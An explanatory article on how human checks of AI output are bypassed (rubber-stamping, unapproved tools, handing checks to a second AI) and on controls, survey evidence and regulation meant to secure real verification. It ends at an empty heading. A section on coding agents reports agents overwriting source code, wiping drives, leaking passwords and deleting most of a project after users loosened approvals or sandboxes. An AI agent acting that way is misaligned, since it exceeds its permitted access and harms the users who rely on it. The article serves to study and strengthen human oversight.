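# Keeping human checks on AI output from being bypassed: rules, logs, forced steps, audits, training and change triggers

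## What counts as bypassing a check on AI output?

Human verification of AI output means that a person compares the output with its source, or with independent evidence, to find out whether it is right. Many organisations let staff use AI tools, for example to draft letters, summarise case files, extract figures or write code, only if somebody checks the result before anyone relies on it. They require this because wrong output often reads as fluently as right output, but the requirement is easy to get round. A workflow bypass happens whenever people use AI output without the verification that their organisation's procedure requires, whether they meant to evade the rule or ran out of time.

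### Verification and sign-off

In the ordinary workflow, an AI tool produces an output. A reviewer, whose job is to verify outputs before use, compares it with the source. A named person then signs it off, and the organisation uses it. In a small team, the reviewer and the signer are often the same person, which makes it easy to treat checking and signing as one step.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a workflow in a university course. A model generates study materials from the course's own documents, a named expert checks them against those documents, and students receive them with a label disclosing both the AI origin and the check. The expert knows which texts to compare the output with, but the check still takes considerable work and knowledge of the subject.

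Sign-off is a named person's recorded acceptance of an output for use. It shows that someone approved the output, but not that anyone verified it. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a page from a course on language models, distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority.

Auditors drew this distinction long before generative AI. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the United States, warned that a signature on a management review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. They told auditors to look instead at the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate discrepancies, and at what the reviewer concluded. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations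 Support Visual Evidence Checking*, applied a similar standard to AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays. They used eye tracking to see whether people looked back at the original image after viewing the AI's output, because accepting the output doesn't show whether someone checked the image.

### Five ways round the check

Unapproved tool use, often called shadow AI, bypasses the check by moving work outside the workflow where output is reviewed. Suppose a housing office has licensed one summarising tool and sends all its output to a reviewer. A caseworker who finds the tool slow pastes a tenant's letter into a chatbot on her own phone and copies the summary into the file. Even if she read the summary carefully, the reviewer never saw it, and the office does not know there was an AI summary to review.

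A skipped check leaves a gap where the verification should be recorded. Suppose a claims handler has to compare thirty AI-drafted letters with their claim files. He compares twenty and posts the other ten with the sign-off field blank. Anyone can find those ten by looking for blank fields.

Rubber-stamping means signing off on output without verifying it, so the record shows a check that did not happen. For example, a finance manager opens a queue of invoices that an AI tool has sorted into cost categories, selects all of them and clicks "approve". Every invoice now carries her name and a time, though she checked none of them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, calls this ceremonial review, as opposed to substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that being required to click "approve"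 on every decision does not make a person an overseer if they do it without judgement. In *meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, likewise refuses to count a "rubber stamp" as human involvement in a decision.

People can also bypass a check by using an approved tool for a task it wasn't approved for. For example, a company might approve a tool to summarise feedback on training courses and have a reviewer compare a sample of the summaries with the original comments. A manager then uses the same tool to rank job applicants. The reviewer may still check the summaries as required, but nobody compares the rankings with the applications.

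Finally, a reviewer may hand the check to another AI tool. For example, a paralegal who has to compare each citation in an AI-drafted memo with the court's own report might instead paste the memo into a second chatbot, ask whether the citations are correct, and sign when it answers yes. This case needs closer examination because it looks more like diligence than the others do.

But the second tool's answer is also AI output. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model checking its own work cannot detect its consistent errors, and that even a perfect automatic checker would determine whether a result is correct without making anyone accountable for it. A different model can still share some of the first model's errors, though perhaps not all. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes checking AI-produced research with several tools and sending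 their disagreements to a person, but it acknowledges that a claim every tool misreads in the same way will appear to have no problems.

Evidence on how AI reviewers behave comes from software. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) classified 4,789 review comments on proposed changes to the instruction files that steer coding agents. It found that 73.9% of human comments raised a concern, compared with 57.4% of AI comments. Another 18.9% of human comments were bare approvals such as "looks good to me", while 39.5% of AI comments summarised the change without judging it. Such a summary resembles a review and would reassure a paralegal in a hurry. The figures don't measure whether the concerns were correct, and a bare approval may follow a careful reading.

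None of this rules out AI as an aid. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, some respondents described using AI to analyse a suspicious change or to design tests for it. The paralegal could have asked the second chatbot to locate each passage and then opened the court's report herself. What matters is whether she ends up comparing the memo with the source. (An organisation could also decide that an automatic check is good enough for some outputs and write that into its procedure. Relying on the automatic check would then be no bypass, though it might be a mistake.)

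### Errors and exceptions that are not bypass

A reviewer can do everything the procedure asks and still accept a wrong output. One common reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of alerts, without other evidence or despite evidence to the contrary. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

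In one experiment, 120 medical students prescribed for invented patients using software with a built-in drug reference, and were told to double-check any alerts against it. Without alerts, the students missed the real prescribing error in 49.1% of scenarios. When the software failed to flag that error and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed the error in 77.8% of scenarios. They also left out the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

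Such numbers alone don't distinguish automation bias from bypass, because a student who never opened the reference has skipped the check, and automation bias can be the reason. But Lyell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which some people made errors after viewing all the information they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

A study of radiologists is a clearer case, since reading the image was the task itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The system was simulated and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so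 the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital. The study still matters for the definition because the radiologists already had the evidence in front of them, so a control that made them open the image would not have helped.

An authorised exception is not bypass either. During a flood, a water company's duty manager may decide to send an AI-translated warning before the translator has checked it, because an hour's delay is worse than a clumsy sentence. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) says such an exception should leave a record of the responsible owner, the reason, the scope, the evidence available at the time and the required follow-up. Without that record, the exception looks the same as a skipped check, and staff under pressure can treat the check as optional.

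Plenty of AI output doesn't have to be verified under any procedure, so using it unchecked doesn't bypass a check. Aalto University gives formatting text and summarising logs as examples of low-risk, reversible work where approving every output would waste time.

### Sorting the controls

Controls against bypass are of three kinds. Procedural controls are rules about who does what, technical controls are built into the software, and training develops what people know and can do. Controls also differ in whether they prevent a bypass or detect it afterwards. The PCAOB staff also wrote of preventing or detecting accounting errors, and added that some risks need several controls in combination.

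A forced step is an action the software requires before work can continue, such as opening the source or filling in a field. A seeded error is a known mistake an auditor places among the outputs to test whether reviewers find it. In a blind re-review, a second person repeats the review without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. A change trigger is an event or measured threshold, named in advance, that sets off new testing, training or approval.

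| Control | Sort | Main function | A bypass or failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and sign-offs | Procedural | Prevents; a blank sign-off also reveals a skipped check | Rubber-stamping |
| Usage logs | Technical | Detects | Work in a tool that the organisation does not monitor |
| Forced steps | Technical | Prevents | Meaningless text typed to get past the step |
| Audits with seeded errors or blind re-review | Procedural | Detects | Outputs that never reach a reviewer |
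| Role-based training | Training | Prevents | Skipping by people who know how to check but lack time |
| Change triggers | Procedural | Detects a change, then sets off prevention | Changes that nobody named in advance |

The sorting is rough, since a log that staff know about may deter as well as detect, and a forced step can be a weak control even when it is built into software. Jarmak distinguishes a mechanical gate, which blocks an action until some condition holds, from an attentional gate, which shows a person evidence and prompts them for a decision. A mechanical gate may enforce the wrong condition, and an attentional gate "may obtain a click without scrutiny".

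### Counting what gets through

To tell whether a check works, an organisation has to know whether each output was right and whether the reviewer accepted it. Together, these give four possible cases.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | *a*: correct acceptance | *b*: miss |
| Reviewer rejects or changes | *c*: false correction | *d*: correct rejection |

Three rates follow.

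- Miss rate = *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept.
- False correction rate = *c* / (*a* + *c*), the share of right outputs that reviewers reject or change.
- Acceptance rate = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), the share of all outputs that reviewers accept unchanged.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used this table to score 2,784 people who checked emission figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The paper calls the miss rate undercorrection and the false correction rate overcorrection.

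The acceptance rate is the easiest of the three measures to collect because it is the only one that doesn't require knowing which outputs were right. It is also the hardest to interpret, since it depends on both the quality of the tool and the behaviour of the reviewer. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, but also reading individual cases, because a high correction rate does not by itself show good oversight.

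### A worked example

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs a week and 50 of them are wrong. A full check takes 6 minutes and catches a wrong output 80% of the time. For simplicity, assume that reviewers never reject a correct output, that approving without a check takes no time, and that errors are as common among unchecked outputs as among checked ones. The example leaves out time spent correcting errors.

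Checking everything takes 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. Reviewers catch 40 of the 50 errors and 10 get through.

Now suppose that reviewers approve 40% of the 1,000 outputs without checking them. Checking the other 600 takes 60 hours. Those 600 contain 30 errors, of which reviewers catch 24 and miss 6. The 400 unchecked outputs contain 20 errors, so 26 errors get through in total.

| | Everything checked | 40% approved unchecked |
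|---|---|---|
| Hours of checking | 100 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 24 |
| Errors let through | 10 | 26 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 52% |
| Acceptance rate | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Sign-offs on record | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If reviewers leave a share *s* of outputs unchecked and miss a share *m* of the errors in the rest, the overall miss rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*. With *s* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.2, that is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

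The sign-off records look the same in both weeks because reviewers correct the outputs they reject and then sign those off too. The acceptance rate changes by only 1.6 percentage points, and it would change by the same amount if the tool made fewer errors. If only 30 outputs were wrong and reviewers checked all 1,000, they would catch 24 and accept 97.6%.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes this pattern in institutions where review work exceeds capacity. Reviewers keep approving work and reporting throughput as before, so nothing seems to have changed from outside. The paper argues this without measuring it, but simple arithmetic supports the claim, since an organisation that pays for 60 hours of a 100-hour job will have a shortfall whatever its procedure requires. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical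 capacity to judge independently.

Two of the assumptions matter a good deal. The first is that errors are as common in the unchecked outputs as in the rest. Reviewers may be able to tell which outputs are safe to approve without checking, and if the 400 unchecked outputs contained 5 errors instead of 20, the total getting through would be 14 rather than 26. The second is the 80% catch rate, which is plausible only for some kinds of error. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants, who were online workers rather than professional reviewers, caught 82% of wrongly copied figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. If all 50 errors were of that harder kind, full checking would let about 35 through, and leaving 40% of outputs unchecked would raise that only to about 41.

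## How often are checks skipped, and why?

The 40% of outputs that went unchecked in that example was an assumption. A real figure is hard to get because an output approved without a check leaves the same record as a checked one. Researchers have asked people what they do, counted what they click, and planted wrong outputs to see who accepts them. These studies don't give a single rate that holds across workplaces, but we can learn a good deal from them about when people skip checks.

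### What workers report

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, so the answers are nearly two years old. They asked the employees in the sample, who numbered more than 32,000 according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, how they use AI at work. The consulting and accounting firm KPMG helped to fund the survey, but researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it independently.

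Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it: 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. Because the 66% includes people who skipped the check even once in a hundred outputs, it doesn't show that two-thirds of AI output goes unchecked. Many respondents may also have had no check to bypass, since only about two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

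The figure also varies by country. University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) put it at 51% in New Zealand. New Zealanders may check more, or they may be less willing to admit that they don't. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think people may still have under-reported behaviour that makes them look bad.

Skipped checks are harder for an organisation to detect when employees hide their use of AI. In the global survey, 57% of employees said they had done this, for example by presenting AI output as their own work. But 56% had also used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it, so some apparent evasion is probably confusion about the rules.

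A newer survey comes from Macabacus, which sells review tools for financial documents. It polled its own users in finance and professional services and published the results in September 2026. Under30CEO reports that 62% thought at least one AI error had reached a customer or a senior colleague in the past year. Only 23% worked somewhere with all four of the controls Macabacus asked about: a named reviewer, a list of approved tools, a check for factual accuracy and a check that the output matched the company's brand. Someone whose firm lacked only the brand check would fall outside the 23%. The 62% figure reflects what respondents believed about errors, and an error can get past a reviewer who did check. I'd take it only as a reason to think that many people in these jobs distrust their firms' checks.

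### What software records show

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and act on the user's computer, leave better records than office chatbots do. They often ask permission before running a command or changing a file, and the software can count every answer. Answering these prompts isn't quite verification, because the user is judging a proposed action rather than a finished output, but in both cases a person is supposed to look before something goes ahead.

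Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, and Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the user to approve. Users reject 39% of these plans and 3% of individual permission requests, so they are willing to refuse what the tool proposes. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, but she is less likely to have a preference about how to list the files in a folder.

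Many users stop the prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). These figures are easier to interpret than the approval rate because users can't review prompts they don't see. Some of the users are hobbyists, so not every case is a bypassed check in a workflow. Anthropic published the figures to promote an automatic check that replaces the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people handle prompts badly.

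People who switch off the prompts can still be paying attention. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study, reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from inspecting each step to watching the run and stepping in. That could be a sensible way to supervise a fast system, provided they step in before the damage is done.

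Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Some agents overwrote source code, and others wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. In 80 of the reports (28%), automatic approval contributed to the problem because the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user got a prompt, but it didn't give enough information for a proper decision. A few reports fall into both groups.

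Comparing this 28% with Anthropic's 25% of sessions doesn't show how much automatic approval raises the risk. The reports cover 13 different products over two years, people post about disasters far more readily than about uneventful sessions, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a flaw that had not yet caused demonstrated harm. The reports do show that some real losses involved skipped approvals. In one case, a user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

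*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that developers merged AI-co-authored code changes faster than changes written by people alone, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. This would be worrying if the changes were equally difficult, but it might be reasonable if developers gave the AI the easier jobs.

### Tests with a known error

Experimenters can remove doubt about whether an output was right by planting a wrong one. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86.4%.

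The testers had less to lose than developers at work, because they were in an environment built for the study and none of their own projects were at risk. Some may have assumed that nothing bad could happen, which was true because only the text of the prompt had changed. So 86.4% is probably too high for people protecting their own files. But even if real developers caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still let through more than half.

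In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), primary-care doctors sent patients erroneous AI-drafted messages without editing them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in live pilots, by contrast, seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. This is somewhat reassuring, but an edit doesn't prove that a doctor verified the message, since they can soften its tone and still leave the wrong dose in it.

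People accepted errors in these tests, but they might have accepted the same errors from a colleague, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate that effect. The sample was more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a score the researchers had deliberately made wrong, then gave a revised mark.

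The researchers told teachers, at random, that either another teacher or an AI system had set the score. They also randomly made the score too harsh or too lenient, independently of its stated source. The student work was the same throughout. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limits their ability to pick out flattering results afterwards. Their measure, the grading fairness gap, was the distance between the teacher's revised mark and an objective rating of the work.

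When the score was too harsh, teachers' corrected scores were 22% further from the objective rating if the original score was labelled as the AI's rather than a colleague's. For example, a 10-point gap under the colleague label would be about 12.2 points under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

So the teachers deferred to a strict machine rather than to machines in general. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash Business School that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". The data are consistent with her reading: teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility accounted for more than half of the effect in the harsh condition. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign the beliefs.

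If the result carries over to other work, it matters most where a tool's typical mistake is to refuse or mark down, such as rejecting a valid insurance claim. The reviewer would correct less of the error, and the claimant would bear the cost. The 22% figure itself is not a reliable estimate for such settings. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often people skip checks, because every teacher was asked to review the score.

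### What reaches the courts

Some failed checks become public through court filings. Damien Charlotin keeps a database of filings that contain AI-invented material, such as citations of cases that don't exist, and it listed 1,333 in April 2026. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so the count can't be turned into a failure rate. It also leaves out inventions that neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

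An invented citation in a legal filing is unusually good evidence of a skipped check. A lawyer who searches for a case that doesn't exist will find nothing, so if the citation is still in the filing, most likely nobody searched, or somebody asked another AI tool and relied on its answer. A misread mammogram is weaker evidence, because a radiologist can look straight at the image and still misread it.

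### Why approving is easier than checking

The most basic cause is that checking takes time and approving without checking takes almost none. If a check takes *c* minutes, a share *p* of outputs is wrong, and reviewers miss a share *m* of the errors they check, catching one error takes an average of *c* / (*p*(1 − *m*)) minutes. In the previous section's worked example, a check takes 6 minutes, 5% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of the errors, so catching one takes 150 minutes. The table shows how this time changes as the tool gets more accurate and the other numbers stay fixed.

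| Share of outputs that are wrong | Checks for each error caught | Hours for each error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 125 | 12.5 |
| 0.2% | 625 | 62.5 |

Two and a half hours may be a bargain if the error would have cost the organisation a client. But the reviewer sees it differently. She spends the time herself, 24 of her 25 checks turn up nothing, and if she skips one, somebody else will probably suffer the consequences. The better the tool gets, the more each check feels like a waste, and at some point it may really be one. (Rare errors are also harder to spot for someone who is looking, which is a separate problem.)

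Checking can also use up the time the tool was supposed to save. The review of patient messaging found that AI drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote, and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. If reading and correcting a draft takes as long as writing the message, clinicians can save time only by reading less carefully.

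Developers similarly report that agents now write much of the code and leave them to review it, which many find harder. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 83% said that agents had reduced their workload. But 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

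### Prompts, pressure and poor tools

Repetition makes matters worse. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Part of that drop may have occurred because hasty testers got through more prompts and so made up more of the group later on. But testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, and fatigue can't explain most of those approvals.

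People may skip checks partly because of what the approval prompt shows them. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt usually displays a command and not what the command will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it lets through whatever code the script contains. Someone who receives hundreds of these requests in a session, and can't judge most of them, learns little by reading the next one. A "don't ask again" button treats repeated approval as a settled preference. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn tool makers against treating it that way, since it may only mean that the user is tired.

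Pressure at work is a plausible cause too, though the evidence is thinner. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who felt more strain also reported more complacent use of AI, which includes relying on output without evaluating it. The correlation was 0.31, which means that strain and complacent use share about a tenth of their variation. The direction is uncertain, because careless use of AI could lead to mistakes and then to strain. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study did say that time pressure affects how closely they look, as do their trust in the agent and the importance of the task.

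Output targets would probably have a similar effect. If a manager counts finished cases and nobody counts errors found, the fastest reviewer looks like the best one. Workers may feel milder pressure even without a formal target. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. Nicole Gillespie told HR Grapevine (2025) that people feel they have to use the tools "just to keep up".

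People may also avoid the official tool because it doesn't suit their work. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of those who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools that their employer provided (people could choose both). Where employers had banned generative AI, 67% of employees said they had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already doing this, so the ban need not have caused the uploads, but it plainly hadn't stopped them. Gillespie said that people hide what they're doing if employers prohibit generative AI.

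Safeguards, like tools, can be poorly suited to the work. Some coding agents run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking ordinary work such as running tests or building a project. The agent then asks to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these requests some users turn the sandbox off, which also removes its protection against dangerous commands.

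Hospital staff were bypassing checks long before generative AI. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses worked around barcode systems meant to match each medicine to the right patient. Nurses had to deal with barcodes that wouldn't scan, damaged wristbands and failing scanner batteries while patients still needed their medicine. A manager who looked only at the missed scans wouldn't have seen these causes, and disciplining the nurses wouldn't have fixed them. Similarly, when many people in one team bypass the same check on AI output, it's worth finding out what the check stops them from doing before writing a stricter rule.

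### Are people simply careless?

A simpler explanation is that some people are careless and would skip any check. If carelessness were the main cause, one would expect people who are careful about one thing to be careful about others, and people who know the risks to take fewer of them.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of the developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, and 67% among the rest. Most of the careful code reviewers therefore still often approved other actions without close review. The survey is too small to rule out a real difference between the two groups, but any difference is unlikely to be large.

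Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. Heavy users of agents might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Something about the developers' work that the survey didn't capture probably leads both to knowing about the dangers and to approving actions without close review.

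The experiment with teachers is a cleaner test of whether carelessness explains skipped checks. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so careless teachers should have been about equally common in every group. Carelessness alone would have left a colleague's harsh score standing as often as the AI's. Monash Business School reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score, which doesn't fit the carelessness explanation either.

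Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern among employees in general. Those with AI training were more likely than others to report inappropriate or complacent use (63% against 46%) and to say they usually engage critically with AI (53% against 40%). People who use AI for many things and decide each time whether a check is worth the trouble could well report both behaviours, unlike people who are careless in general.

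Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave their agents in each of 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers and differences between the kinds of work for only 2.1%, while about 70% had neither source. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, so some of an organisation's staff probably skip checks much more than others. This may not all be due to carelessness, because developers also differ in their employers, their deadlines and what they have at stake.

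The way a check is built seems to matter more than carelessness, which may explain some individual cases but is, on balance, a poor explanation for how common skipping checks is. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes to the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without a close look. These developers may simply be more cautious, but Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a diff gives them something concrete to check.

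## Who must check, and do written rules and sign-offs secure it?

If the design of a check matters more than the checker's character, the place to start is the rule that names who checks what. Legislators and regulators have already written part of that rule for some kinds of work. Their requirements differ considerably, and they still leave employers to decide much of the detail that makes a check effective.

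### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools that rank job applicants and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that drafts ordinary business letters normally falls outside this category, so the Act does not require human oversight for most office uses of AI.

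For high-risk systems, the Act divides oversight between two parties. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret an output, disregard it or stop the system. The provider must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

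A deployer could meet much of Article 26 without anyone comparing an output with its source. The article requires capable overseers, but it doesn't set a share of outputs that they must verify, and it lets the deployer decide how to organise their work. Article 14 is stricter about one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law exempts the police or border authorities.

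Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For some of those products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where other safety law gives equivalent protection. Advice from before July 2026 often gives the old starting date of August 2026.

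The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in early 2027 and keeps the same design could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years.

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers AI systems generally, but the Omnibus weakened it. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of it, and under the new text they needn't guarantee any specific level in any individual. An employer could probably comply by offering a decent course, even if it didn't change how anyone checks AI output.

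### Meaningful involvement in the UK, independent judgement in Arizona

UK data protection law tests for human involvement in each decision. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). The definition matters only for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as turning down a job applicant.

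The ICO explains how it reads these rules in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which it put out for consultation on 31 March. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the draft requires the reviewer to be trained and to take an active part, and that helping to design the system doesn't count. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and must be able to use it before the decision takes effect. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe said it expected the final guidance later in 2026.

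In the UK, rubber-stamping a decision makes it a solely automated one. That doesn't automatically make it unlawful, but the organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention. An organisation that believed it had a human reviewer may have set up none of these safeguards. The ICO appears to suspect this of recruiters, since Chambers quotes it as concluding that more safeguards need to apply than its evidence suggests are in place.

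Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) relays the regulator's advice, under the earlier rules, that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because a careful reviewer of an accurate tool will also agree with it nearly every time.

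The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) took effect at the end of June 2026. It requires a health insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer refuses a claim or a request for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

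The enacted text of the law never mentions AI, although the Arizona Medical Association, which introduced the law, presents it as a protection against AI in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026). According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, an earlier version would have banned using AI to deny claims and classified denial without individual review as unprofessional conduct. Legislators dropped both provisions.

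Because the Act doesn't mention AI, an insurer can't escape the duty by arguing that its software isn't AI. The Act covers only refusals, which makes sense if reviewers generally behave like the Greek teachers in the last section, who corrected less of an error when a harsh score seemed to come from a machine. But the word "solely" makes the duty easy to meet. A director who reads the software's recommendation and glances at the patient's notes has arguably not relied solely on the software. The Act sets no minimum for what the director has to read, requires no record of it and contains no penalty of its own.

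### A drug maker that let AI write its procedures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has acted against a company for using unchecked AI output, relying on a manufacturing regulation that doesn't mention AI. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is the agency's warning letter of 2 April to the owner of Purolea, a firm in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic products, including remedies for shingles and genital herpes.

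FDA investigators inspected the site over three days in October 2025. The owner told them that she had used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, to help the firm comply with FDA rules. The agents had produced the drug specifications, the firm's procedures, and its master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.22(c), requires a drug maker's quality unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. The owner had not reviewed the AI's documents for accuracy and compliance. The FDA cited this failure as the violation and did not object to drafting with AI as such.

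The firm had also distributed its drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. When investigators pointed this out, the owner said she hadn't known the law required validation, because the AI agent had never told her.

Her reply shows a problem with starting a review from the output. A reviewer could have compared every sentence the agents wrote with a reliable source, found them all correct, and still missed that validation was absent, because no sentence mentioned it. To find the gap, the reviewer would have had to start with the regulations and look for each requirement in the documents. This takes longer and requires more knowledge, so it is hard for a firm that turns to AI because it lacks that knowledge.

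The AI documents were a small part of what had gone wrong. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes, adequately testing its ingredients or reviewing batch records. The FDA did not blame AI for any of this, and a company that doesn't review its own batch records might well have accepted a human consultant's documents just as readily. Purolea is therefore poor evidence that AI leads firms to neglect their checks, but much better evidence that a regulator will enforce a general duty to check, whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft.

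Purolea stopped making and distributing drugs. The FDA told the owner that if she resumed with AI's help, an authorised person from the quality unit would have to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The firm would still have to work out how that person should check it.

### Writing the procedure

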